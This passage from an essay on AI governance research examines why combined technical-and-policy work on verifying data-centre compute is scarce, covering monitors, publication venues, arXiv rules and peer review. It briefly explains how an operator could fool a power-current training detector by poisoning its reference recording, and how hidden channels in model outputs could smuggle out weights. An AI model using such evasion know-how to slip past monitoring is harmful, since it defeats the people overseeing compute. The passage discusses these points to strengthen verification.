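The literature on data-centre inspections is small and began largely with overviews. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) discussed how to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. The same year, Scher and Thiergart published their much longer survey on the website of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues released their RAND working paper, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, published a technical report on verification by Harack and colleagues. Two more taxonomies followed in 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* in April and *How to Catch a GPU* in July.

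The hands-on work is more recent. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's power-cable probe, both from 2026, learned from labelled examples to recognise training, and both did worse against some disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to avoid this weakness. The inspector records only the work the operator is allowed to do, and the system flags anything that looks different.

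Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training inserted between ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor's weak point is the reference recording of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in that recording would exceed it. If an operator secretly runs training during 5% of the recording, the threshold rises to the level of training. Adding 18 windows of training to a set of 340 made one kind of disguised training undetectable, and the monitor gave no warning. The inspector therefore has to be sure what the chip was doing during the recording. That depends partly on what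 access the agreement allows, so negotiators have to deal with this statistical problem too.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked on a different component. They designed a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the traffic. The inspector keeps the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks fingerprints at random and requires the operator to show that declared work produced the data behind them. If a fraction $p$ of the records are false, $k$ random checks expose at least one with probability

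$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

so 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

Cankaya and colleagues set aside four related problems: which workloads an agreement should forbid, whether declared work complies, how to replay the computation exactly, and how to stop information leaving the building by other routes. They have designed the device but haven't yet built and tested it.

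This doesn't look like an abandoned topic. Cankaya and colleagues' paper appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2026, so at least one prestigious venue will publish some of this work. At least six overviews of the topic have appeared since 2024, but the technical papers each develop one component and assume the rest, and none of them tests a sensor, a detector and an inspection rule together. The shortage is in work that fits the components together, which is where we would expect it if the incentive argument is right.

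The authors' affiliations give some indication of who funded the work, though they aren't grant records. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and RAND are nonprofits, and Harack and colleagues' report came from a university institute. Cankaya and colleagues list MATS (a research training programme), a hardware governance lab in Oxford, the nonprofit SaferAI, the company Martian and RWTH Aachen University. Kimpson is a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, also affiliated with MATS, and used a chip hosted by Amodo Design. These affiliations suggest that much of the support came from organisations that don't depend on conference papers as a university department does. That counts somewhat against premise 4, the claim that other rewards don't make up for the missing credit.

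### Rival explanations

The missing combined tests have five plausible explanations besides rewards for single-discipline work, and each predicts something that the incentive explanation doesn't.

| Explanation | What one would see if it were the main cause | What one would see if academic incentives were |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentives | Companies avoid unprofitable topics of every kind, and universities take them up | Universities avoid work that spans fields too |
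| Secrecy | Many people work on the problem without publishing | Few people work on it at all |
| Lack of access | Work follows once researchers get models, hardware or data | Researchers with access still choose single-field topics |
| Too few people trained in two fields | Secure, well-paid posts stay empty | Such posts fill quickly |
| Difficulty | Many attempts and few successes | Few attempts, some of which succeed early |

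**Commercial incentives.** *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classifies 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback (39%) and interpretability, the study of models' internal computations (24%), together accounted for 63% of the papers. Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each topic helps a company's reputation, prepares it for regulation or makes its products more useful.

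They identified three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: simple models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them, risks from interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the outset. Much of this work needs only technical researchers, so commercial motives can leave a gap even where the work crosses no disciplinary boundary. An AI company also has little commercial reason to help inspectors monitor its own chips unless regulations require it.

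Delaney and colleagues left technical AI governance out of their count, so their study can't show how much work companies do on inspections. Universities are a better test of whether commercial incentives explain the lack of research, because they don't sell AI products. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, universities gave only 6% of their research to the high-risk areas, compared with 4% for companies. Commercial incentives can explain the low share at companies, but the low share at universities must have another cause.

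**Secrecy.** Companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing can help competitors, and that describing a defence can help attackers get around it. Zhang cites a review of model theft whose authors knew of no industry defences against several threats, and notes that such defences may exist in private. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which may partly reflect a decision to keep results internal.

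Counting or interviewing staff would settle the matter, but these studies count only papers. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the data-centre problem, because an operator and an inspector who distrust each other both need to know how the device works. Cankaya and colleagues assume a fully open specification for this reason. Governments could still be doing classified work on verification, which a count of publications would miss.

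Strauss and colleagues blame much of the gap in research on deployed AI on a lack of access to data. Companies hold the logs of how people use their systems, and outside researchers see only fragments. This is a strong explanation for topics such as persuasion, where researchers need to observe real users over time.

This explanation accounts for less in the case of data-centre inspections. Kimpson got useful results from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Cankaya and colleagues think a first demonstration of their device could need only the device, one server to run a model and another to check the results. They expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time, which they estimate at a few months for a small team. A small combined test wouldn't need the cooperation from a data centre that a monitoring system for 100,000 chips would.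 It more likely hasn't been done because nobody has assembled and paid the team.

**Too few people may be trained in two fields**, but none of these studies tests this explanation. The evidence from the example is mixed. Kimpson, working from a mathematics department, completed an experiment on chip measurements, so someone can contribute a component without formal training in every field involved. But Cankaya and colleagues want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack their design, and a convincing test would need them.

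Some of the missing expertise may exist outside AI. Baker and colleagues borrow two methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency: cameras that reveal tampering, and checks of a building's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms. People who can run such inspections could join a project without becoming machine learning researchers.

Skills and incentives are also hard to separate as explanations over time, because students train for careers that look promising. A shortage of people with two sets of skills could result from ten years of rewarding only one. Results from programmes that train people in two fields should help separate the two explanations, especially if graduates return to single-field work after the funding ends.

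Parts of the problem are plainly hard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that the secure areas built into AI chips still need research before they can support governance. An inspector needs evidence of what the chip ran, while the operator needs to keep customers' code and data confidential. Cankaya and colleagues found a serious leak in their own design, where small random variations in a model's output can carry hidden messages. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out about 40 million hidden bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

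Other parts may have looked hard because few people had tried them. Scher and Thiergart doubted power readings, but within two years a handful of researchers had achieved high detection rates on single chips. Scher and Thiergart may still be right, since Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the detector. But quick progress by very small teams is more typical of a neglected problem than of one that many people have tried and failed to solve.

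A problem's difficulty can also depend on who works on it. Readings of a whole building's power use are useless if other computing that draws a lot of power runs beside the AI chips, and an engineer might spend years trying to separate the two. Scher and Thiergart propose a rule that AI data centres do nothing but AI work, and rate it as highly feasible within one to two years. An engineer can't make that rule alone, though, and negotiators may not know that it would remove the engineering problem unless an engineer tells them.

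## What conferences, journals and archives accept

Suppose someone does assemble a team to test a sensor, a classifier and an inspection rule together. Their paper reports measurements from a few chips, shows how an operator might forge or hide the readings, and recommends what an agreement should let inspectors do. Before reviewers judge the paper's quality, a venue has to decide whether it publishes this kind of work.

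### How venues enforce their scope

A conference's call for papers lists the topics it covers and the kinds of contribution the organisers want. Authors choose a subject area when they submit, and the organisers use it to find reviewers. The data-centre paper could go under hardware, security, classification or regulation, and its reviewers will probably be experts only in the area the authors picked. The organisers can also reject a paper without review (desk rejection) if it is off topic, is too long or breaks a rule.

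Page limits are harder on cross-disciplinary papers because they have to introduce each field to readers from the others. If a nine-page paper in a single field needs one page of background, it has eight pages left for its contribution. A paper of the same length spanning three fields might need three pages of background, which leaves six.

Computer science conferences also generally forbid authors to submit the same work to two venues at once, so that two sets of reviewers don't spend time on one paper. This is reasonable, but authors who can't tell which field will want their work have to guess, then wait months to find out whether they were right.

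American law reviews, by contrast, allow simultaneous submission. Authors routinely send one article to dozens of journals and use an offer from one to hurry a decision at another. The data-centre team can't do this while a conference is considering the same paper, because the conference's ban on simultaneous submission covers journals too.

### Where the data-centre paper would fit

The classifier would fit most naturally in the main track of a machine learning conference. ICML's 2026 call for position papers describes the conference's main track as emphasising original research and novel results. Unusual hardware wouldn't rule the paper out, since ICML published Cankaya and colleagues' design for fingerprinting a data centre's traffic. But a recommendation about inspectors' rights is neither a new method nor an experimental result. The authors could put it in the introduction or discussion,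 where it would probably do little to raise the paper's score.

The big security conferences come closer to accepting the whole paper. They publish work on machine learning and hardware, USENIX Security has listed research on security law and policy among its topics, and the data centre's operator clearly fits the role of attacker. But a security paper starts from a threat model, and the natural way to write this one is to treat the inspectors' rights as an assumption in that model, when the team wanted to work out what those rights should be. They would end up publishing a good test of one inspection regime without addressing which regime to choose.

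Law review editors would want the other part. Articles often run to 20,000 words or more, which leaves plenty of room to argue about access, confidentiality and thresholds. The experiment would shrink to a few pages of background, and the students who edit most American law reviews aren't equipped to check it.

| Venue | Fit | Part that would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conference, main track | In part | The case for a particular inspection rule |
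| Machine learning conference, position track | In part | The experiment |
| Security conference | Nearly whole | The choice of inspectors' rights |
| Law review | In part | The experiment and the attacks |

The team could split the work into three papers, which might bring more credit than a single one. But none of the three would have much room for the combined result, that a certain sensor is good enough only if inspectors are allowed to visit monthly.

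### Position papers at NeurIPS and ICML

A position paper argues for a view about what should be done, so a position track seems a natural place to publish that finding. The NeurIPS 2026 call for position papers is unusually open to other disciplines. It lets authors support a position with arguments, experiments or syntheses of literature, and encourages methods from other disciplines "without restriction". Authors can declare their disciplines when they submit, which helps the organisers find suitable reviewers. The call also asks authors to supply background, because readers may not know their subject.

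The same call excludes two kinds of paper that people working between fields often write. The first is literature reviews, the sort of overview that makes up much of the writing on data-centre inspections. (Some security conferences do invite "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which organise what a field has found.) The second is papers that clearly meet the criteria for another NeurIPS track, and authors have to explain in up to 250 words why theirs belongs in this one.

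That second exclusion is awkward for the data-centre team because experimental evidence is allowed, but a better experiment makes the paper look more like a main-track submission. The organisers have some discretion, since such papers "may" be rejected. A cautious author would still play down the experiment, which is a bad way to present the first combined test of an inspection system.

ICML also separates position papers from research papers. Its call for position papers invites positions on regulating machine learning, including licensing and monitoring after deployment, and asks reviewers to look for a "call to action" that says who should do what. A recommendation to treaty negotiators would meet those criteria very well. Reuel, Soder and colleagues published their argument that governance needs technical research as an ICML position paper in 2024. But the call discourages technical papers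 with "a minor persuasive element" and directs papers that describe research without advocating a position to the main track.

Conferences have good reasons to keep the tracks apart. Reviewers of a position paper are supposed to judge whether it makes a well-supported case that deserves discussion, even if they disagree with it. If authors could choose freely, some would send weak experiments to the position track, hoping for a more lenient review.

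Choosing the wrong track can delay a paper by months. NeurIPS doesn't allow switching between tracks, and it treats a paper sent to two of them as a double submission, which can get it rejected from both. Full position papers were due at NeurIPS on 6 May 2026, with decisions on 24 September. ICML's deadline was 28 January. Authors who alternate between the two conferences therefore get at most two attempts a year. At that rate, the hypothetical mixed paper from the earlier calculation, with its 10% chance of acceptance, would be rejected nine times on average, over four and a half years.

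Journals with rolling submissions avoid the problem of fixed deadlines. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Reuel and Bucknall's long survey of technical AI governance. NeurIPS would have excluded the survey from its position track as a literature review, and it would not have fitted into nine pages.

### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

For a long time, a researcher whose paper was hard to place in a conference or journal could post it on arXiv, the archive where most machine learning papers appear before formal review. Posting brings less credit than publication, but it makes a dated, citable version available to the people who might use it.

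arXiv has never accepted everything. Its volunteer moderators can move a paper to another category, or decline it if it doesn't fit the classification scheme. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces and proposals for future research among the things arXiv typically turns away. A plan for a combined inspection test, written to attract collaborators, could fall foul of that.

In October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it would consider review articles and position papers in computer science only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. Moderators had previously accepted some at their discretion. According to 404 Media, arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, and that language models had made such papers easy to produce. arXiv described the change as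 stricter enforcement of existing policy.

The Decoder reported that the rule does not apply to research papers, including those on the social impacts of technology. Position papers about society are still covered. A moderator would therefore let the data-centre paper through if they saw it as an experiment with policy implications, but would ask for proof of peer review if they saw it as a policy argument with an experiment attached.

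In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested the reasoning behind the rule. They had a language model use titles and abstracts to sort computer science papers from 2020 to 2025 into reviews (including surveys and position papers) and everything else. They then used two detection methods to estimate how much of each group was machine-written. One relies on the frequency of certain adjectives across a group of papers, and the other, a commercial detector called Pangram, classifies papers one at a time.

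Both methods support arXiv's claim that machine writing is more common in review papers than in other papers. For 2025, the adjective method gave estimates of 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers, and Pangram gave 43.3% and 23.3%. But reviews are a small share of computer science papers, so Elazar and Antoniak estimate that machine-written non-reviews outnumber machine-written reviews by almost six to one. On that estimate, even a perfectly enforced rule on reviews would cover only about one in seven machine-written papers.

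The same figures suggest that the rule holds back roughly 2.5 human-written reviews for every machine-written one, using the adjective method's 2025 estimate, or roughly 1.3 using Pangram's.

That cost falls unevenly across fields:

| arXiv category | Share of papers classed as reviews or position papers |
|---|---|
| Computers & Society | 49.2% |
| Cryptography & Security | 15.2% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% |

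A paper in Computers & Society, where a good deal of AI policy work goes, is therefore more than eight times as likely to fall under the rule as one in Machine Learning. Elazar and Antoniak warn that Computers & Society could lose half its papers. That is an upper limit, since some of these papers pass peer review and can be posted afterwards. The 49.2% figure may also be unreliable. The classifier scored 92% on F1, a standard accuracy measure, but the hand-labelled papers used to test it were easy to classify, because half contained words like "survey" and the other half words like "experimental". A legal argument about compute thresholds may contain neither kind of word, and arXiv's moderators might classify it differently from the classifier.

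The rule delays most of the mixed papers it covers. A machine learning researcher can post an experiment the day she finishes it, but someone who submitted a position paper to NeurIPS in May 2026 had to wait about 20 weeks, until the decision in late September, before arXiv's computer science section would consider it. The arXiv version would miss a government consultation that closed in July.

There are ways around the rule. Think tanks publish on their own websites, as RAND did with Baker and colleagues' working paper, and legal scholars have their own archives. Stanford advertised the Stanford Digital Repository to computer scientists affected by the rule, but only Stanford authors can use it. Most of these alternatives are open only to people whose institution provides them. At least two overviews of hardware governance still appeared in 2026 despite the rule. It is a nuisance for cross-disciplinary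 work but probably only a minor cause of the shortage, which began before October 2025.

arXiv is under pressure too. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, along with almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limits each author to two new submissions a month in every subject. A team that splits one project into three papers might have to spread them over two months, but that delay hardly matters.

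A stricter rule from May 2026 affects joint authorship more directly. arXiv will ban authors for a year if their paper contains clear signs of unchecked machine output, such as a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes (Maruccia, 2026). Each author is fully responsible for the whole paper. This is sensible, but it makes a lawyer responsible for a machine learning section she may not be able to check, and an engineer responsible for the case citations.

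### How NeurIPS screened position papers in 2026

The NeurIPS position paper track also had a problem with machine-written text. Its 2026 rules required authors to write the final paper substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS then checked submissions with Pangram, an AI-text detector, and the track's chairs published the results in a blog post (NeurIPS, 2026).

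Pangram divides a paper into passages of roughly 250 to 350 words and flags those it classifies as machine-written. A paper's score is the share of its passages that are flagged. On the first run, 273 of 969 submissions scored 100%. Long passages can inflate scores, because Pangram might flag a mostly human-written passage for containing a little machine-written text. The chairs therefore repeated the check with passages of about 100 words, which cut the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%.

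They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review:

- 77 had a score of at least 90%.
- 79 had a score of at least 80% along with other grounds for suspicion, such as an author with another desk-rejected paper.
- 22 had a score of at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or made no declaration.

Another 123 papers (12.7%) scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until 15 June to prove they had followed the rules. They had to supply a version history with drafts from before and after the AI edits, and show that the edits added no new substance.

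How many innocent authors did this catch? As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 FAccT conference, all from before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more. If the true rate of false alarms is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 159 papers is

$$(1-p)^{159}$$

which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1.9%. So this test alone can't exclude a false-alarm rate of 1.9%, or about 18 papers among 969. The real number is probably much smaller, since the audits that the chairs cite put Pangram's false positives below 0.1%.

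It is less clear what happens to papers that people wrote and a machine then edited heavily. The chairs tried a dozen uses of AI on ten passages, a small sample, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. The chairs also classed translation, restructuring and heavy line editing as only borderline permissible. Cross-disciplinary teams have more use for these than most teams do, since three people who write in the styles of three disciplines might well ask a chatbot to make their draft read like one paper.

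Still, the case for screening is strong, and in one respect stronger for mixed work. The chairs argue that machine-written text moves the work of checking from the author to the reviewer. A reviewer of the data-centre paper already has to take some of it on trust, because few people can judge both the circuit measurements and the treaty law. Fluent text that no human has verified makes that worse. Screening also frees reviewers' time, and people who can review mixed papers are scarce.

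The blog post doesn't break the rejections down by discipline. NeurIPS let authors declare their disciplines at submission, so it could work out whether screening rejected a larger share of cross-disciplinary papers than of others. Without that comparison, there is no good reason to think it did.

### Which topics count as AI safety

The organisers of a venue devoted to AI safety would still face the scope problem, because they would have to decide what AI safety includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple answer, the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

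Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers would agree, if asked, that AI safety includes any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, but don't talk or act accordingly. Some reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, and some treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Work on bias, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of power then counts as marginal or as outside the field, although it plainly aims to reduce harm from AI. They think the boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult, and that it matters more once journals, conferences and funders organize themselves around it.

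Whether inspecting data centres counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. It describes AI safety as an area of machine learning that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour. Inspections fall outside this definition because they address the risk that a government trains a forbidden model on purpose, and that model may behave exactly as its developers intended. They clearly count as AI safety under the Safety Conception.

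Proponents of the Safety Conception don't weigh a drawback of its broad definition when they set out the idea. In a discipline organised around a method, reviewers know what good work looks like. Security reviewers, for example, expect a realistic threat model. A field defined by its purpose admits proofs, interviews, treaty analysis and chip measurements, and has no common standard for comparing them. The Safety Conception would put the data-centre paper within a safety conference's scope, but the organisers would still have to find reviewers who could assess it.

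### Venues founded for mixed work

Several conferences already exist for work that crosses disciplines. They differ in which fields they bring together and in whether they publish the papers they accept.

IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that began in 2023, publishes proceedings and takes position papers and systematisations of knowledge as well as ordinary research. Of the venues here, it looks the best for the technical half of the data-centre paper, with the treaty as background, because its reviewers are likely to understand both the classifier and the attacks on it.

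FAccT, the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, the AAAI and ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, both date from 2018. Both combine computer science with law, philosophy and the social sciences, and both publish proceedings. The NeurIPS chairs chose FAccT for comparison because its papers resemble many NeurIPS position papers in style and content. A paper on who should have access to a data centre and who should hold the inspectors to account would suit either conference, but one focused on the current in a power cable would be an odd fit.

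FAccT has also let authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings. This helps mixed teams, because a computer scientist usually wants the conference publication, while a lawyer or economist may need to keep the paper free for a journal. The option only helps if the team can agree on which of them gets the credit.

Since 2025, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has held a conference that covers both technical and policy questions. Its scope is about as wide as the Safety Conception, so the whole data-centre paper could plausibly fit. But the conference is so new that hiring committees have had little time to form an opinion of it.

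The remaining two are better for meeting people than for earning credit. The ICML workshop on technical AI governance covers almost exactly the right topics, but ICML workshops don't publish formal proceedings, and their organisers must reapply each year for a place on the programme. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, runs Technical Innovations for AI Policy, a meeting in Washington built around talks. More than 150 people came in 2025 to discuss subjects such as chip-tracking devices and secure facilities for testing models, and over 200 came in March 2026. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety also held a workshop in 2026 on verifying AI systems from training to deployment.

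These meetings help researchers from different fields meet, which proceedings don't do. A security researcher can hardly recruit a treaty lawyer she has never met. A team that forms this way still needs somewhere to publish.

How much a mixed venue helps an author depends on how much weight employers give its papers. In the earlier invented example, raising the mixed paper's chance of acceptance from 10% to 25% removed part of its disadvantage, but only because employers still gave it half the weight of a single-field paper. If they don't know the new venue and give its papers only a fifth of a single-field paper's weight, the author gains nothing, because $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.10 \times 0.5$.

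### Two precedents from computer security

Computer security has founded mixed venues before, and two of them have lasted about twenty years or more.

The Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) first met at Berkeley in 2002, with the security engineer Ross Anderson and the economist Hal Varian among its organisers. Participants studied why systems stay insecure when people know how to fix them. Part of the answer was economic. A bank that can pass card fraud losses on to its customers, for example, has less incentive to prevent the fraud. Security engineers had no theory of such incentives, and economists had barely studied them.

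The Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2005. It combined security with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. A typical paper might report whether people understand a browser's security warning or can remember the passwords that a policy requires.

SOUPS now publishes its proceedings through USENIX and meets alongside the USENIX Security conference. Security and human-computer interaction both treat conference papers as serious publications, so a SOUPS paper can count in either field. WEIS instead posts papers online and leaves authors free to send them to journals, where economists need to publish to be promoted. Some have gone to the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, a dedicated journal for this kind of work founded in 2015.

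I suspect that the size of the projects mattered as well.

Working alone, a security researcher who learned some economics, or a psychologist who learned some security, could write a good paper for either venue. Newcomers could start with a small project, such as an experiment on password rules or a model of who bears the losses from fraud. In the terms of Kitcher's model, the first few people to arrive could make progress without waiting for a critical mass.

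It is harder to establish whether the two venues brought career credit. Two regular WEIS authors, Tyler Moore and Rainer Böhme, became professors at Tulsa and Innsbruck, but such examples are weak evidence because the people who tried this work and failed to get a job are much harder to find. The large security conferences provide better evidence, since they now list usable security among their topics. A researcher who studies warnings and passwords can publish there and earn the same kind of credit as a cryptographer, even from committees that don't know what SOUPS is.

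SaTML could follow the same path as SOUPS, since machine learning and security both reward conference papers and already publish attacks on models. Work that includes lawyers looks more like WEIS and needs an arrangement that still allows journal publication. SOUPS researchers could start small, for example by testing a password rule on volunteers. Neither precedent covers a project that needs three fields at once and can't start small, such as one that depends on a treaty.

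## How reviewers judge work that spans fields

Once a conference agrees to consider the data-centre paper, its organisers have to find three or four people to review it. Large conferences can't do this by hand. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the main track had 20,518 reviewers.

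### How conferences match papers to reviewers

Software gives each pairing of a paper and a reviewer a score, usually by comparing the text of the submission with papers the reviewer has written. Many conferences also let reviewers bid, which means looking through abstracts and marking the papers they would like to review. A program then assigns all the papers at once. Let $s_{pr}$ be the score of reviewer $r$ for paper $p$, and let $x_{pr}$ be 1 if that reviewer gets the paper and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the program maximises

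$$\sum_{p,r} s_{pr}\,x_{pr}$$

subject to three rules: every paper gets the same number of reviewers, no reviewer gets more than a set number of papers, and nobody reviews a paper by a close colleague.

This sum treats each reviewer separately, so it doesn't account for whether the reviewers together cover the whole paper. Suppose the text of the data-centre paper is 60% machine learning, 25% security and 15% law, and the software scores matches by cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two mixtures of topics agree. A machine learning specialist scores 0.90, a security specialist 0.37 and a lawyer 0.22. The software would pick three machine learning specialists, and nobody would check whether the operator could forge the readings. Someone who works equally in machine learning and security would be much more useful, but gets the same 0.90 as a machine learning specialist.

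Real systems represent text in more detail than this. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who each oversee a batch of papers, can also correct a bad assignment. They will probably choose one reviewer from each field, each able to judge one part. Few people can judge two parts, and those who can quickly reach the limit on papers per reviewer.

Conflict rules shrink that group further. NeurIPS bars people from reviewing a paper if they have written an original research article with one of its authors in the last three years. This has little effect in a field with thousands of reviewers, but the literature on data-centre inspections is small. Kulp has recently written with Gargiulo, Baker and O'Gara, so the rule could exclude several of the people best able to review Kulp's next paper.

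Bidding should help, because a reviewer who knows both fields can spot a mixed paper that the software would miss. But dishonest reviewers can use bids to get assigned their friends' papers. For this reason, NeurIPS relied less on bids and more on automatic matching in 2025, though its chairs thought the matching had probably introduced other errors. They also said the field had become so broad that existing reviewers might not be qualified to review some newer topics.

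### When two of three reviewers must approve

Suppose a paper has three reviewers who decide independently, and it needs two approvals. If each reviewer approves with probability $p$, the paper passes with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The paper passes 65% of the time at $p = 0.6$ and 35% of the time at $p = 0.4$, so a 20-point difference in each reviewer's probability of approving becomes a 30-point difference in the paper's chance of acceptance. At a more selective venue, the two acceptance chances differ by fewer points, but the ratio between them is larger. The 25% and 10% chances in the earlier invented example would require approval probabilities of only about 0.33 and 0.20.

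Reviewers aren't fully independent, though. Three people from one field tend to like the same things and overlook the same mistakes, and they may read one another's reports before scoring. If they always agreed, the paper would pass 60% or 40% of the time, as it would with a single reviewer, and the vote wouldn't magnify the difference.

With one reviewer from each field, each reviewer judges a different part of the paper. If the security reviewer finds that an operator could forge the readings, a careful area chair would treat the objection as decisive, because approvals from a lawyer and a machine learning researcher don't address it. If every specialist has a veto, the paper needs all three approvals, and its chance of acceptance falls to 22% at $p = 0.6$ and 6% at $p = 0.4$. The veto is useful when the specialist has found a real flaw, but it does harm when she objects only because the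 paper doesn't look like work in her own field.

NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement largely determines the programme. In 2025 the conference often accepted papers that area chairs had defended against reviewers' objections, and it rejected some highly rated papers after area chairs found serious problems. A paper that spans fields therefore needs an area chair who understands how its parts fit together. For 2026, NeurIPS is trying out area chair summaries that authors receive before they respond to reviews. These could especially help authors whose reviewers want incompatible changes.

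Those demands can differ even when everyone is reasonable. *Identifying Reviewer Disciplines* (2023), a proposal to study how reviewers' disciplines affect their judgements, describes complaints about reviewers who apply another field's methods and standards of evidence, but calls these complaints anecdotal. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) wants AI safety claims held to the kind of worst-case standard that security reviewers already apply. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The numbers are rough because the sample was very small and only one person coded it, but they suggest that a strict security reviewer would find fault with much published alignment work, including papers that stay within one field.

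### How much reviewers disagree about ordinary papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 it gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them (26%). In 2021 it repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers by lottery would disagree on about 35%, so reviewing is more consistent than chance, but not by a wide margin. In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

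Many single-field papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by another. An author whose mixed paper is rejected with a baffled review from another discipline will naturally blame that discipline, but the paper might have been rejected anyway. Individual stories of rejection are therefore weak evidence that reviewers penalize mixed papers. Detecting such a penalty requires a large number of decisions on both mixed and single-field papers.

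### Mixed topics and mixed references

The best such evidence comes from physics publishing. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) covers 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics journals between 2018 and 2022, including rejected ones. Earlier studies of papers mostly covered published work, so they couldn't show whether reviewers had accepted only the very best interdisciplinary papers.

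Xiang and colleagues measured two things separately. One is how mixed a paper's topic is, judged from its title and abstract. The other is how mixed its knowledge base is, judged from the works it cites. Both use the same index:

$$I = 1 - \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the paper (or of its references) that belongs to field $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between fields $i$ and $j$, which is 1 for a field and itself. For example, a hypothetical paper split equally between two fields scores 0.25 if their similarity is 0.5, and 0.45 if it is 0.1. Combining distant fields therefore scores higher than combining neighbouring ones.

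The two measures pointed in opposite directions:

| One standard deviation more mixed in | Chance that a reviewer is favourable | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.4 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
| References | 0.7 points higher | 0.9 points higher |

Papers with mixed topics usually have mixed references too, so for many of them the two effects partly cancel out. Xiang and colleagues found that even papers with highly mixed topics did no worse when their references were also highly mixed. At journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary or listed under several subjects, each kind of mixing was associated with better results.

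For mixed topics, acceptance fell three times as much as reviewers' approval did. Editors may also be penalising these papers, for instance by rejecting some before review. But the study counted a recommendation to revise as favourable, so its data don't distinguish lukewarm reviews from enthusiastic ones.

These effects are far smaller than the ones I invented to illustrate the argument, where spanning fields cut the chance of acceptance from 25% to 10%. By the study's estimate for topic, a paper with a 25% chance would fall to about 24% if its topic were one standard deviation more mixed. At three standard deviations, close to the most mixed topic the index allows, it would fall to about 22%. If I use 22% instead of 10%, the single-field paper earns about 11 times as much credit per month, down from 25 times, and almost all of the remaining advantage comes from employers, shared authorship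 and slower work.

These numbers should not be applied directly to AI safety, for two reasons. Physics journals rarely receive papers that combine fields as far apart as circuit measurement and treaty law. The sample also omits many rejected papers, because Xiang and colleagues needed a public record of each manuscript to measure its fields, and papers that were never published or posted often have none. Rejected papers made up 60.5% of all submissions but only 45.1% of the sample. If researchers abandoned papers that combined fields after poor reviews and rejection, the study would understate the penalty.

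Xiang and colleagues suggest that authors writing for a single-discipline journal keep the topic inside that discipline and cite widely. The data-centre team could therefore present its work as a paper on classifying workloads, with references to hardware attacks and arms control. Reviewers might well accept that paper, but treaty negotiators would be less likely to find it.

### Expertise, novelty and the whole design

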